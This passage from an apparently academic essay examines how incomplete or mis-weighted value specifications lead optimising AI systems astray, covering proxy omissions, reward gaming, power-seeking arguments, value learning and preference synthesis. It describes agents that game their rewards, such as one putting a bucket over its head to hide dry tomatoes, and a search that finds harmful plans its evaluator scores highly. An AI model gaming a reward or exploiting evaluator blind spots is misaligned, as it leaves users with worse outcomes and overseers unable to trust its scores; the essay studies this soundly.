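The harm from omitting a value depends largely on diminishing returns. If the constraint is instead a + b ≤ 4, the goods always exchange one for one. A robot that lists only a, and keeps all the resources in use, can then drive b as low as it likes while total utility, a + b, stays at 4. Compactness fails in this case because the states worth at least zero form an endless strip. Omissions can still do harm when compactness fails, but the harm may depend on which good is omitted. If utility were a + 2b under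 the same constraint, listing only b would raise utility forever, while listing only a would lower it forever (author's own examples).

### Small steps that go the wrong way

The theorems describe where the robot finishes, but an inspector might also ask whether each improvement along the way is real. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022), by Joar Skalse, Nikolaus Howe, Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and David Krueger, studies this question. A policy is a rule for what the system does in each situation, and a pair of reward functions is hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy reward while lowering the true one. If no such change exists, anyone can raise the proxy reward without lowering the true one. Cross and colleagues summarise the main finding as follows: essentially all pairs of reward functions are hackable.

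A slight error in a reward function often leaves the ranking of the obvious choices intact, which can make the finding seem too strong at first. The robot in the earlier example can take the short route, which breaks a vase and scores 7, take the detour, which scores 6, or stay put, which scores 0. If the vase is worth only half a point to the user, the true values are 6.5, 6 and 0. The formula omits the vase but still ranks these three policies in the correct order.

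Stochastic policies, which choose between actions with fixed probabilities, remove this protection. Suppose the robot takes the short route with probability 0.9 and otherwise stays put. Switching from the detour to this policy raises the expected proxy reward from 6 to 6.3 but lowers the expected true reward from 6 to 5.85 (author's own arithmetic).

The same thing happens with almost any error. The three policies and their mixtures form a triangle, with the policies at the corners. Mixtures that the proxy scores equally lie on a straight line, and the lines for different scores are parallel. The true reward gives another set of parallel lines. If the two sets meet at an angle, then from any point inside the triangle, moving in some direction raises the proxy score and lowers the true reward. The only exceptions are when the lines coincide and both scores rise in the same direction, so the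 two functions rank every mixture identically, or when one function gives every mixture the same score. The argument extends to more policies and longer sequences of decisions, because a policy's expected reward is still a weighted sum of how often it leads to each situation and action.

A finite set of policies allows only finitely many comparisons, and a small error may be too small to reverse any of them. That is why the formula was safe when the robot could choose only among the three policies themselves. But a larger error can reverse a comparison even when there are few policies. If the vase is an heirloom worth twenty points, the short route has a true value of −13, and switching to it from the detour raises the formula's score but lowers the true value, even without mixtures.

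Unhackability is a demanding test, and failing it isn't always serious. In the half-point vase example, the proxy is hackable, but the robot that maximises its score still takes the short route every time, which is what the user would most want. However, the designer can't assume that a higher score always means a better outcome, as she does when she compares two versions of the robot by their scores.

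### When an omission does little harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that driving every unlisted attribute to its minimum "may not even be suboptimal". In the content example, if diversity and well-being could not fall below 5, the system would finish at (5, 5, 5, 5), which is the best possible state even though both unlisted attributes are at their minimum. A system that starts from a poor state can also do well despite an omission. From (1, 1, 1, 1), with a utility of 4 and most resources unused, it would reach a utility of 14.1 even if diversity and well-being fell to zero (author's own arithmetic).

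Goods that don't compete for resources are safer still. In the model, everything draws on a single pool of resources. If revenue and engagement instead shared one pool, diversity and well-being shared another, and the system couldn't move anything between them, it would gain nothing by lowering diversity. Real resources are rarely this separate, because money, time, electricity and floor space can serve many purposes. A more capable system may also find exchanges that its designer didn't know about.

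The means available to the system also matter. *The Myth Of AI* locates the danger in the actuator, the part of a machine that acts on the physical world, and argues that a swarm of small killer drones would be equally dangerous whether teenagers or an algorithm controlled it. This usefully corrects arguments that consider only objectives, because a robot that can't reach the vase can't break it. But once the robot can reach the vase, its objective determines whether it goes around it. Many of the parts a household robot needs to do its job, such as wheels and a motor, can also damage things the specification omits.

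An omitted attribute may also improve along with the listed ones. Quick deliveries usually bring hot coffee, so a formula that includes time but omits temperature may serve the user well for months. This holds as long as the robot saves time by moving faster. If it finds it can save another minute by switching the kettle off early, its score rises but the coffee arrives lukewarm. A year of records showing that fast coffee was hot would not have revealed this problem, because the robot had not yet tried that method. Since optimisation searches for better methods, a correlation found in past records is evidence only about the methods the system has already used.

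The remaining protection is to optimise only a little. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, within some region around the starting state, every gain in the proxy is a gain in utility. This holds if the designer lists the attributes with the highest sensitivities in that state and the robot is efficient, meaning that it takes from unlisted attributes only what it puts into listed ones. In the content example, the sensitivities at (1, 1, 7, 7) are 0.5 for revenue and engagement and about 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designer has listed the right two. At (5, 5, 5, 5) all four sensitivities are equal and the improvement stops.

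A designer who has only the list cannot tell whether this result applies. It requires the listed attributes to have the highest sensitivities, and she can check this only if she knows what the unlisted attributes are and how much they currently matter. The result also assumes that the robot is efficient, which excludes one that ruins an unlisted attribute for a tiny gain in a listed one. Without this assumption, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find no amount of optimisation that is safe in the worst case. One of their remedies, in which a person keeps revising the proxy, builds on this theorem about small steps.

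### Proxies that omit nothing

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems assume that a faulty proxy omits some attributes entirely. In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth examines when maximising a proxy utility function is harmful, and suggests that the answer creates problems for applying decision theory. Cross and colleagues report that he found Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's work insightful but too narrow, because it considers only what he calls "subset proxies". A proxy could instead respond to every attribute but be simpler than the true value function, and he regards such proxies as equally worth studying.

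A star rating could be a proxy of this kind. Suppose the household replaced its formula with the user's rating of each delivery on a sliding scale. A broken vase, a loud motor and cold coffee would all lower her rating, even if it weighed them clumsily. The proof of the first theorem no longer works for such a proxy, because letting any attribute get worse now lowers the robot's rating. Cross and colleagues use a different argument to show that the result can still be very bad if the proxy weighs the attributes wrongly enough.

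Neth's objection narrows the range of cases that the theorems cover, but doesn't weaken them where something is missing. An inspector who finds evidence of a faulty proxy therefore hasn't necessarily found evidence of an omission, and a specification that gives every attribute even a small weight behaves differently from one that leaves some out.

To test how small the weight on the second good can be, the robot in the world with two goods now gets the proxy a + wb, where w is that weight. The proxy is exactly right when w is 1. The other rows show where the robot finishes if the designer gives b too little weight (author's own arithmetic).

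| Weight on b | Final value of b | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | −0.26 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | −7.2 | −5.0 |
| 0.01 | −99.6 | −95 |
| 0 | no limit | no limit to the loss |

The theorem distinguishes sharply between listed and unlisted attributes, but the damage grows gradually as a listed attribute's weight shrinks. Any positive weight stops the fall somewhere, because the robot eventually has to give up more b than the extra a is worth to it. Halving the weight causes a loss of about a fifth of a point. A weight of a hundredth also stops the fall, but only after a loss that the user could hardly tell from the effect of omitting the attribute entirely.

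### Slight errors and catastrophic ones

Some philosophers think that warnings about AI infer disaster too quickly from the existence of an error. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, challenges the argument that AI systems with many different goals would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He grants that systems will be misaligned to some degree. A system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody has reason to fear it. He asks what supports the much stronger claim that the argument needs.

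Thorstad describes two kinds of error that would be serious enough to cause a catastrophe. In "catastrophic underweighting", a system assigns far less disvalue than it should to some forms of human disempowerment. In "rapid swamping", it values some other goal so highly that an achievable amount of that goal outweighs the disvalue of disempowerment. Thorstad accepts that developers do reward the wrong things. One agent, rewarded for leaving few visibly dry tomatoes, learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. Another, meant to stack a red block on a blue one, was rewarded for the height of the red block and learned to stand it on end before letting it fall. But he thinks no such case shows that errors of this kind will grow to the scale of a catastrophe.

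The green tea example is a spurious item with a small weight, which is about the mildest fault a specification can have. An omission gives the missing attribute a weight of zero, the most extreme underweighting possible short of valuing the attribute's loss. Whether this leads to catastrophe depends on factors such as how low the attribute can fall and whether it competes with something on the list. A preference for the blue mug and a concern for people's freedom would both get a weight of zero if omitted, but only the second omission would be serious.

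Thorstad writes that money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Each of these values limits what he will do for the sake of the others. He argues that a system with a normal range of values would be similarly restrained. By the same reasoning, a value missing from the specification restrains nothing. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a single omission is enough for the robot to exhaust whatever was left out.

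The existing theorems do not establish how likely such gaps are. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that they have proved only that catastrophic proxies exist, and that estimating a probability would require some account of which proxies training tends to produce. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem is stronger in one respect, because it covers every incomplete proxy that rises with the attributes it lists, whichever one the designer chooses. But its conditions may not hold. For example, the system may not optimise to the limit, or the omitted attribute may not be able to fall far enough.

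Thorstad also argues that language models no longer have the kind of goal that makes these examples alarming. Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and induces tumours in every living person to speed up its trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best model, to suppose that it was superintelligent and had only this aim. It proposed sensible strategies, and when he suggested inducing tumours, it refused on the grounds that its purpose was to reduce suffering.

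The answer shows that the model could recognise a consideration that the instruction left out. It is weaker evidence about what a system would do over a long search for higher scores, because answering a direct question about tumours involves no such search, and the question itself mentioned the missing consideration. Still, the answer exposes the original story's assumption that the instruction to cure cancer quickly is the whole value specification. For the model that Thorstad questioned, the specification also included whatever its training had taught it about suffering, which no one could have found by reading the instruction.

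## Whether to write values down, learn them or specify a procedure

A value specification can be a written instruction or a trained model, and an inspector has to look for omissions in different places in each. Much of the literature on value loading is about which form to choose. Designers could write the values down, have a machine learn them from people, or specify a procedure for working them out. More recent proposals aim only for acceptable results, or rely on what language models already know.

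### Writing values down

The main attraction of a written list of values is that people can inspect it. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, conclude that a machine's goals must be explicit to be safe, although they doubt that anyone has yet found a satisfactory set. The definition of completeness applies directly to such a list. Any value its author leaves out has a weight of zero unless a separate default covers it.

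Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) is a much-cited attack on this approach. It describes a man in a wheelchair whose mother is trapped in a burning building. He has an Outcome Pump, a mindless device with a tiny time machine inside that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. He can also set a different reset probability for each outcome. If heads has a 99 per cent chance of a reset and tails has 1 per cent, a fair coin ends up tails 99 times in 100. The pump only optimises, making outcomes with lower reset probabilities more likely.

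The pump can't take instructions in English, so the owner identifies his mother with a photograph and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If he had ruled out explosions, she might have fallen from a window and broken her neck. The pump also has a regret button, and its formula gives a huge negative score to any outcome in which the owner presses it. A burning beam kills him as he reaches for the button. The formula penalises pressing the button but not regret, so this outcome scores well.

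The owner's formula measures only his mother's distance from the building, so it gives the same score whether she is alive or dead fifty metres away. He could add a term for her survival, but Yudkowsky points out that the owner also cares about her health, her state of mind, her contact with her family and the life of the family dog. Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

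Yudkowsky thinks this morality has a finite description because a brain is finite. If he is right, that answers the particularists' worry that the relevant considerations are endless, at least for one person's judgments. But an inspector who knows that a complete description exists still needs a way to check whether a particular specification is complete.

The story's lesson also depends on how much the pump can do. Yudkowsky makes an exception for genies that are not very powerful or intelligent. A rescue robot that can only raise a ladder could work with a much shorter specification.

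### A future without boredom

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that even if a long list of values contains nearly everything, a single omission can ruin the result. He imagines a mind with almost all human values except boredom, our desire not to do the same thing over and over. It replays one highly optimised experience until the end of time. Another mind values the feeling of having made a discovery or helped a friend, but not actually doing either. Yudkowsky claims that several such omissions would each destroy all the value in the future, though he doesn't think every omission would.

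Boredom is easy to miss because it concerns whole sequences of experiences. Suppose a machine chooses a film for each of a hundred evenings and adds up the scores. The user's favourite scores 10 and a hundred other films score 9 each. The machine shows the favourite every evening, because that totals 1,000 and a hundred different films would total only 900. If her enjoyment halves with each repeat, those evenings are worth only about 20 to her (author's own arithmetic). An inspector who asked her about each film separately would find every score correct, because the mistake is in adding the scores without considering repetition.

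Yudkowsky argues that a successful mind need not develop a taste for novelty by itself. A machine maximising a score has reason to explore only while it might find something better with a reasonable amount of effort. After that, it does best by repeating its best option. People would still get bored at that point, because they want novelty for its own sake.

Commenters on the essay questioned whether a long list of values needs to survive intact. One cited the chess computer Deep Blue, whose utility function had 8,000 parts. The commenter argued that anyone who knew it aimed to win at chess could reconstruct what they needed, and that human values might similarly be details that serve a simpler purpose. Another commenter replied that if Deep Blue took joy in those parts for their own sake, losing them would be a disaster for it, however well it played. A short statement of purpose can replace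 the list only if people's values are means to something else, which is also what the hedonist has to show.

Others objected that the danger depends on one AI gaining an overwhelming advantage, because competing systems would stop each other from relentlessly optimising a single function. That objection concerns how far optimisation can go and doesn't supply any values missing from the list. The film example also doesn't depend on such an advantage.

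### Moral theories as lists

A designer might borrow one of the systematic accounts of what matters that moral philosophers have already produced. Muehlhauser and Helm test this idea by imagining a "Golem Genie" that will return in fifty years and enforce whatever moral principles we give it, literally and throughout the universe. If told to maximise pleasure, the genie might fill the universe with tiny minds that replay one pleasant experience. If told to minimise suffering, it might painlessly kill everyone. If told to satisfy desires, it might rewire people to want only to lie on the ground.

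Rules have problems too. They can conflict or fail to cover a situation, and words such as "harm" are ambiguous. If the designer adds rules outside the machine's goals, a powerful machine will look for ways around them. Muehlhauser and Helm call their examples intuition pumps, acknowledge that these can't show that every moral theory would fail, and name thirteen theories they haven't examined.

They also cite evidence that people may not know what belongs on their own lists. In a 2005 experiment by Johansson and colleagues, men chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The researchers sometimes secretly swapped the photographs before asking the men to explain their choice. Very few noticed, and the rest readily gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. One said "I like her smile", although the woman he had originally chosen looked solemn.

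That was a snap judgment about strangers, so it doesn't show that people are equally unreliable about whether they want their mothers to survive a fire. But it is a reason for the inspector not to treat a user's confident explanation of her choices as proof that the specification is complete.

### Learning values from people

A machine that learns values could pick up things people care about but cannot explain. In Daniel Dewey's 2011 proposal, the machine assigns a probability to each utility function in a pool of possible ones, then takes the action with the highest expected value, averaged over the pool. Sotala considers this a reasonable starting point but very general, because neither the designers nor the machine has a criterion for deciding whether a utility function is correct.

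Uncertainty about the scoring function can lead the coffee robot to spare the vase. Suppose its pool contains the original formula (ten points minus the minutes) and a second function that also subtracts twenty points for a broken vase. If the second function has probability p, the short route has an average score of 7 − 20p, while the detour scores 6 under both functions. The robot therefore takes the detour when p is above one in twenty, even if it thinks the vase probably doesn't matter.

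The robot needs little evidence to reach that point. Suppose p starts at one in a thousand, and the robot assumes that people choose the better route nine times in ten. Each time the user walks round the vase, the odds in favour of the second function increase ninefold. After two such walks, p is about 7.5 per cent and the robot starts to take the detour (author's own arithmetic). But if the pool contains only the original formula, the robot treats every walk round the vase as a mistake, and even a thousand walks would not change its route.

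A value learner's pool of candidate functions is complete for a user if it contains one that values situations as she does. Any value of hers that no function in the pool can express will look like noise in her behaviour. Even if the pool is complete, the machine may still settle on the wrong function.

Designers could try to include everything by considering every computer program that might be generating a person's rewards, as Sezener proposed in 2015 in work that Sotala discusses. These programs cover every function a computer can calculate, but nobody can compute the required probabilities exactly. A practical version would have to approximate them, and an inspector would need to know what the approximation lost. Armstrong and Mindermann have also proved that behaviour cannot reveal a person's preferences without assumptions about how rational she is.

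A pool can also be too narrow because of what its functions take as input. A commenter on Sotala's post imagines a simulated person whose decisions depend on random numbers supplied by an overseer. The overseer could look ahead and choose numbers that lead her to decide well. She might object that this takes away her free will, even if she would have welcomed the resulting events. A function that takes only outward events as input cannot reflect her objection, which is to what the overseer knew and did.

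*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) argues that a value learner needs to know why people have their preferences. American law once held that a landowner controlled the air above his land without limit. After the invention of the aeroplane, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision in 1946. A learner that had recorded only "landowners control the air above their land" could not have worked out that people would accept this change, because the new rule did landowners little harm and made air travel possible.

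Sotala suggests that values are concepts that people have come to associate with reward, and that this association makes people value the corresponding situations for their own sake. He lists food, emotions and moral intuitions among the sources of reward, but calls the list illustrative and suggests that a machine could discover others, so researchers wouldn't have to find them all first. Any concept a person has, conscious or not, could be a value. Sotala acknowledges that his framework is not yet specific enough to make new predictions.

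His list of criteria for a good model of human values might itself be incomplete. In 2015 he proposed eight and said he was far from certain that he had found them all. His 2016 paper also lists eight, with some changes. One of the new criteria is about completeness, requiring that a model be suited to "exhaustively modeling different values".

### Specifying a procedure

Designers could instead specify a procedure for working out what is valuable and let a machine carry it out. Bostrom calls this indirect normativity. He argues that a superintelligent machine would probably have more accurate beliefs than ours on most subjects, so we should leave as much of the reasoning to it as we can, including some of the reasoning about which values to pursue.

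The best-known procedure is coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. In the summary that Muehlhauser and Helm quote, it is "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we wished to be and had "grown up farther together". It relies on wishes that converge and don't interfere with one another. The machine predicts those wishes and acts on them.

Muehlhauser and Helm favour this family of theories. Mary wants cake but wishes she didn't. A specification based on her current desires would have to include the craving, but one based on an idealised version of them might not. The approach also allows for moral progress, because it doesn't fix people's values as they are when somebody writes the program. Nobody has to list every value in advance, either. If the flatmates would care about the vase once they learned it was an heirloom, the specification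 covers it.

The inspector now has to check whose views the procedure includes and how it combines them. A procedure that consults only the flat's owners may omit the allergic flatmate's need for a mug of her own. One that acts only on wishes that everyone would come to share may discard a value that matters intensely to one person and not at all to the others. Muehlhauser and Helm leave open whose values to extrapolate, how far those values would converge, and which method to use.

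Idealising people's values can remove some of them. Muehlhauser and Helm see the possibility that values would become simpler as an advantage. They ask whether someone who could choose his own preferences would still demand regular doses of ice cream. Armstrong thinks simplification is the main danger. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he describes a version of himself who wants to be more compassionate and keeps creating successors who are more compassionate still. Eventually one values insects as much as humans, and a later one values rocks as much as humans and removes humans because of the damage they can do to mountains.

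Each step in that story follows from an ideal held at the step before, so checking the steps separately might not reveal a fault. Armstrong's remedy is to stay close to the starting point, but even one sensible correction to a person's values moves her away from it. If the procedure drops something the inspector cares about, she can't tell from that alone whether the procedure made a mistake or she would have changed her mind after more thought.

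### Completely and adequately

In Armstrong's *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* (2018), a complete resolution turns one person's inconsistent preferences into a consistent reward function. Such a resolution can still leave out things that matter. Armstrong counts hedonic utilitarianism as complete because it can rank every situation, even though he thinks it ignores vast parts of human values.

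"Adequately" means that the result must not lead to outcomes that are disastrous by the person's current values, and that any strong value she holds must strongly influence the final reward function unless her other values strongly conflict with it. A slight preference for the blue mug could disappear without violating either condition, but a deep concern for the vase could not.

Armstrong's basic method gives each value a weight, which he suggests measuring from 0 to 100. A value also approves or disapproves of possible rewards, on a scale from −1 to 1. The final function is

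Σ over rewards R of max(0, Σ over values v of w(v) × e(v, R)) × R,

where w(v) is the weight of value v and e(v, R) is how far v approves of reward R.

In one of his examples, a person likes bacon but wants to stay slim. Suppose these values have weights of 60 and 40, and each fully approves of its own reward. A third value, "I'm not worried about my weight", has a weight of 25 and fully disapproves of rewarding slimness. Bacon stays at 60 and slimness falls from 40 to 15. If the third value had a weight of 70, slimness would fall to zero. It could not become negative, because not wanting to care about one's weight isn't the same as wanting to be fat.

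Values can also disapprove of each other. Armstrong puts them in order, lets each value adjust the ones that follow, and averages the results over every possible order. Suppose two values with weights of 40 and 30 fully disapprove of each other. If the value weighted 40 goes first, the weights become 40 and 0. If the other goes first, they become 10 and 30. The averages are 25 and 15 (author's own numbers in both examples). Armstrong says this calculation offers no real insight, but it gives an answer when values refer to one another in a circle.

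Some matters are unlisted because the person hasn't yet formed an opinion on them. Armstrong's example is liposuction, which would allow the bacon lover to stay slim. He will oppose it if somebody first describes it to him as a way for lazy people to cheat, but favour it if they describe it as an efficient way to optimise. Since he has no opinion yet, its weight would be zero, so the AI instead estimates the average weight he would give it in futures where he thinks about it without undue influence from the AI. Somebody must define which futures qualify, and Armstrong calls that definition vitally important and unfinished.

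His later research agenda starts from partial preferences, judgments people make within small mental models. A person deciding whether to invite a friend to the cinema thinks about the film, herself and the friend, and ignores almost everything else. The AI collects many such judgments, extends them to new situations, puts them on a common scale and combines them.

Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that he adds preferences about the world together by default, but combines preferences about a person's own identity in a way that avoids losing too much of any one of them. One such method works somewhat like judging an outcome by its lowest score. Suppose one outcome scores 20 and 0 on two preferences, and another scores 9 on both. Addition favours the first, 20 to 18, but taking the lowest score favours the second, 9 to 0 (author's own example). Such a method protects listed preferences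 from neglect, but it does nothing for a preference that the AI never collected.

Armstrong doesn't expect an exact answer. A person who gives equal weight to two moral theories would usually accept a split of 45 to 55, so he argues that such a shift shouldn't turn a good outcome into a disaster. In the written agenda, he gave this route a 10 per cent chance of success and a 95 per cent chance of producing some ideas that would be very useful to other approaches.

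Kaj Sotala, commenting on the 2018 post, found it hard to assess so many specific choices without knowing the reasons for them. For example, he was puzzled that an irrelevant value and one a person had rejected could both have a weight of zero. Armstrong replied that some of his choices had no deep justification, because he was aiming only for an adequate result. Another commenter imagined a man called John who chooses at random between sleeping, collecting flowers and killing cats, and asked whether the AI would recognise that John has no values or invent some to explain his behaviour. Armstrong conceded that it would project ordinary human properties onto John, which would make every item in his specification spurious.

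The person whose values the AI has worked out may also reject them simply because a machine chose them. Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that he had no way to include this reaction in his system. Her approval is therefore a poor test of completeness, since she might object even if nothing were missing. He has acknowledged elsewhere that the method could omit something, and that he feared he would keep adding patches until he could think of no more.

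### Relying on what language models know

People can now ask a language model about situations that nobody listed. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that models such as GPT-4 can judge ordinary outcomes about as well as people can, and that designers can use those judgments. Specifying human values therefore looks easier than Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had suggested. Someone with an Outcome Pump could ask a model whether blowing up the building was an acceptable way to rescue his mother.

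Yudkowsky and his colleagues Rob Bensinger and Nate Soares replied that knowing human values is different from pursuing them. Bensinger had made the same point in his 2013 essay *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* denying that he had ever argued that a superintelligent machine would find human values hard to understand or predict. He wrote that the essay is about the complexity of what designers need to get such a machine to want.

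Barnett had not claimed that language models care about what they know. He replied that his argument was narrower, and that it could hold even if giving a machine the right goal was still difficult. Yudkowsky agreed that a perfect evaluator might simplify some approaches, but said nobody knew how to make an AI pursue what the evaluator rated highly.

Barnett's narrower argument is the relevant one for an inspector checking whether a specification is complete. If she uses a model to evaluate outcomes, whatever nobody wrote down has to come from the model's training. The model is complete as an evaluator if its judgments respond to every difference that matters among the situations the system could bring about. A document a company publishes to guide the model may be only part of this specification.

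An evaluator can appear to understand human values in conversation and still be a poor target for optimisation, because a system that searches for high scores will also consider unusual plans. Suppose one plan in ten thousand is harmful but gets top marks from the evaluator. A person who asks about a hundred random plans has about a one per cent chance of including such a plan. A system that searches a hundred thousand plans will almost certainly find at least one (author's own arithmetic), and may choose it because of its high score.

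In January 2025, a LessWrong user was still asking in a post's title whether the "hidden complexity of wishes problem" was solved. Thorstad's 2026 conversation with GPT-4o supports Barnett's view that models can recognise considerations missing from an instruction. Cross and colleagues' 2026 work supports the caution about optimisation, because in their model a proxy can respond to everything people care about and still lead to a very bad outcome. Neither shows how often current models would miss something important while searching for a plan.

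The table shows what each position implies about whether someone can confirm that a specification is complete without checking what it omits. The second column gives what each position's authors or critics say, and the third is inferred.

| Position | What its authors or critics say | Answer for the inspector (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| Write the values down | Yudkowsky: no wish smaller than a whole human morality is safe. Muehlhauser and Helm: existing moral theories would probably have unwanted results. | No. Every item can be correct while something is missing from the list. |
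| Learn them | Sotala: a machine could find sources of reward that researchers haven't listed. | Only with an argument that the pool can express whatever matters. |
| Specify a procedure | Muehlhauser and Helm: extrapolation may avoid the need to specify people's current values. | She needn't list every value, but must check whom the procedure leaves out and what the idealisation removes. |
| Aim for adequacy | Armstrong: the result must avoid disaster and reflect strong values. | She can tolerate minor omissions, but must still look for serious ones. |
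| Rely on a model's knowledge | Barnett: models make values easier to specify. Yudkowsky, Bensinger and Soares: knowing values is not pursuing them. | She can ask about matters nobody listed, but good answers to ordinary questions don't cover the unusual plans that a search may find. |

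## Checking what is on the list: trade-offs and items that should not count

A specification of human values that leaves nothing out might still make the wrong trade-offs between the things people care about, or give weight to things that nobody should care about. The definition of completeness allows both faults, so an inspector who somehow knew that nothing was missing would still have to check for them.

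### The wrong rate of exchange

Cross and colleagues, unlike Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, put every attribute that people care about into the score. They define a tradeoff proxy as a continuous scoring function that goes up whenever any attribute goes up. The true value function does the same, so the two can differ only in how much of one attribute makes up for a given loss of another.

Their example is an AI system that buys a restaurant's ingredients and prepares the meals. Its score rises with the number of meals served and with customer satisfaction, and it has accurate data on both. Better ingredients make customers more satisfied but leave money for fewer meals. If the score favours the number of meals strongly enough, the system serves as many as the budget allows and gives up satisfaction completely, even though satisfaction is on its list.

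Let a be satisfaction and b be meals, in suitable units. Neither can be negative, and the budget allows any combination with a² + b² ≤ 100. The owner values each combination at 2a + b. The table shows what a system would choose under several scoring functions and how much the owner would value each choice (author's own arithmetic).

| Scoring function | Choice (a, b) | Worth to the owner, 2a + b |
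|---|---|---|
| 2a + b | (8.94, 4.47) | 22.4 |
| 1.5a + b | (8.32, 5.55) | 22.2 |
| a | (10, 0) | 20 |
| a + 2b | (4.47, 8.94) | 17.9 |
| a + 10b | (1.00, 9.95) | 11.9 |
| a²/40 + b | (0, 10) | 10 |

If the two weights are swapped, the owner gets about a fifth less value than she could have had. The only incomplete function in the table, which ignores meals, does better than three of the complete ones, because b cannot fall below zero here and the owner cares less about b than about a.

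The lowest figure in the table, 10, is also the worst that any tradeoff proxy can do in this restaurant. A combination is on the Pareto frontier if increasing any attribute would require reducing another, and the frontier here is the curve a² + b² = 100. Theorem 6.1 in Cross and colleagues' paper applies whenever the attributes are bounded. It shows that, for any level of true value below the best available, unlimited optimisation of some tradeoff proxy will bring true value down to that level or lower if and only if some point on the frontier has a true value that low. The least valuable point on this frontier is (0, 10), which has a true value of 10.

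The proof has two parts. First, a score that rises with every attribute can't be at its highest where one attribute could still rise without another falling, so the search must end on the frontier. Second, Cross and colleagues take any point on the frontier and construct a surface that touches the available combinations only at that point. They then build a rising function that is constant along the surface and has its highest available score at the chosen point. The last function in the table does this for (0, 10).

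A complete list therefore still guarantees that the system wastes nothing. No tradeoff proxy leads the restaurant to buy no ingredients and serve nobody, an outcome worth zero. Likewise, if the coffee robot can take two three-minute routes and one goes through the vase, any positive weight on the vase makes it take the other. A formula that omits the vase scores the routes equally.

How much this guarantee is worth depends on which combinations are available. Suppose the restaurant has to use its whole budget, and the only available combinations lie on the line a + b = 10. Every combination is then on the frontier, including the worst one. The owner values these combinations at between 10 and 20, and a system that maximises a + 2b picks the one worth 10 (author's own example). Cross and colleagues prove that maximising a tradeoff proxy can produce the worst available combination only if some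 available combination is incomparable with all the others, meaning that each of the others has more of something and less of something else. They consider this possible but rather unnatural.

An inspector can check for wrong trade-offs by asking only about attributes already on the list. Suppose the owner values 2a + b but the specification is a + 2b. The inspector asks whether the owner would give up one unit of b for one more of a. The owner says yes, because she would gain two points and lose one, but the same trade lowers a + 2b by a point, so this one question exposes the swapped weights. The answers needn't be exact, since the owner would lose only about 0.2 points if the specification were 1.5a + b. If value is a weighted sum of ten attributes, nine such exchange rates determine all the weights. The inspector needs to ask more questions when the rates change with the amounts, as when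 making coffee hotter adds little value because the cup is filthy.

### Why including everything is no remedy

A designer who worries about omissions might try to include everything, for example by having the machine copy all of a person's behaviour. The coffee drinker's values presumably affect what she does, but so do her mistakes. Every morning she walks round the vase but also bangs her shin on a low table, and a faithful copy would do both. To copy only her care for the vase, the machine has to distinguish the parts of her behaviour that express what she wants from the parts that don't.

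*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines whether behaviour can supply that knowledge. It describes a person by a reward function, which is what she wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all her rationality, biases and carelessness. An observer sees only her behaviour, and many different pairs of planner and reward function are compatible with it, meaning that each pair would produce it.

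| What she wants | How she acts on it |
|---|---|
| An intact vase and unbruised shins | She plans well but overlooks the table |
| Nothing | She would behave this way whatever she wanted |
| To do exactly what she does, bruises included | She always takes the most rewarding action |
| To avoid everything she does | She always takes the least rewarding action |
| A broken vase and bruised shins | She acts like a careless person with the opposite wishes |

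All five explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation. Watching her for longer can't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows what she would do in every possible situation. Their first theorem shows that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, since there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour.

The third explanation copies everything she does. Its reward function gives one point to whatever she would do in a given situation and zero to anything else. It omits nothing because it takes the whole situation into account, but it rewards banging her shin as highly as sparing the vase. It also gives using a different mug the same score as setting fire to the kitchen, because she would do neither.

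Choosing the wrong explanation of a person's behaviour could lead to a large loss. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a result from Everitt and colleagues about regret, the difference between the best achievable value and the value a machine achieves. Whatever the machine does, there is some reward function by which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible. Without assumptions about how the person plans, we can't use her behaviour to rule out that reward function.

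### Why simplicity doesn't choose

When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists tend to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann found that this rule does not eliminate the theory that a woman hates everything she does. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward function.

Applying the planner to the reward in any compatible pair is a short step that reproduces the person's behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than a description of that behaviour. The explanations in which she wants nothing, wants exactly what she does, or hates all of it add only a few short instructions to that description, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. A program can also turn the sensible explanation into one of about the same length with the opposite values, by reversing the sign of the reward and making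 the planner reverse it back, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite.

The sensible explanation, which separates wants from mistakes, is probably longer than the absurd ones because it has to include the size of each bias in every situation. In anchoring experiments, irrelevant numbers such as the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of the argument as a conjecture, supported by evidence that people disagree about what is rational and that nobody has found a simple way to separate wants from mistakes.

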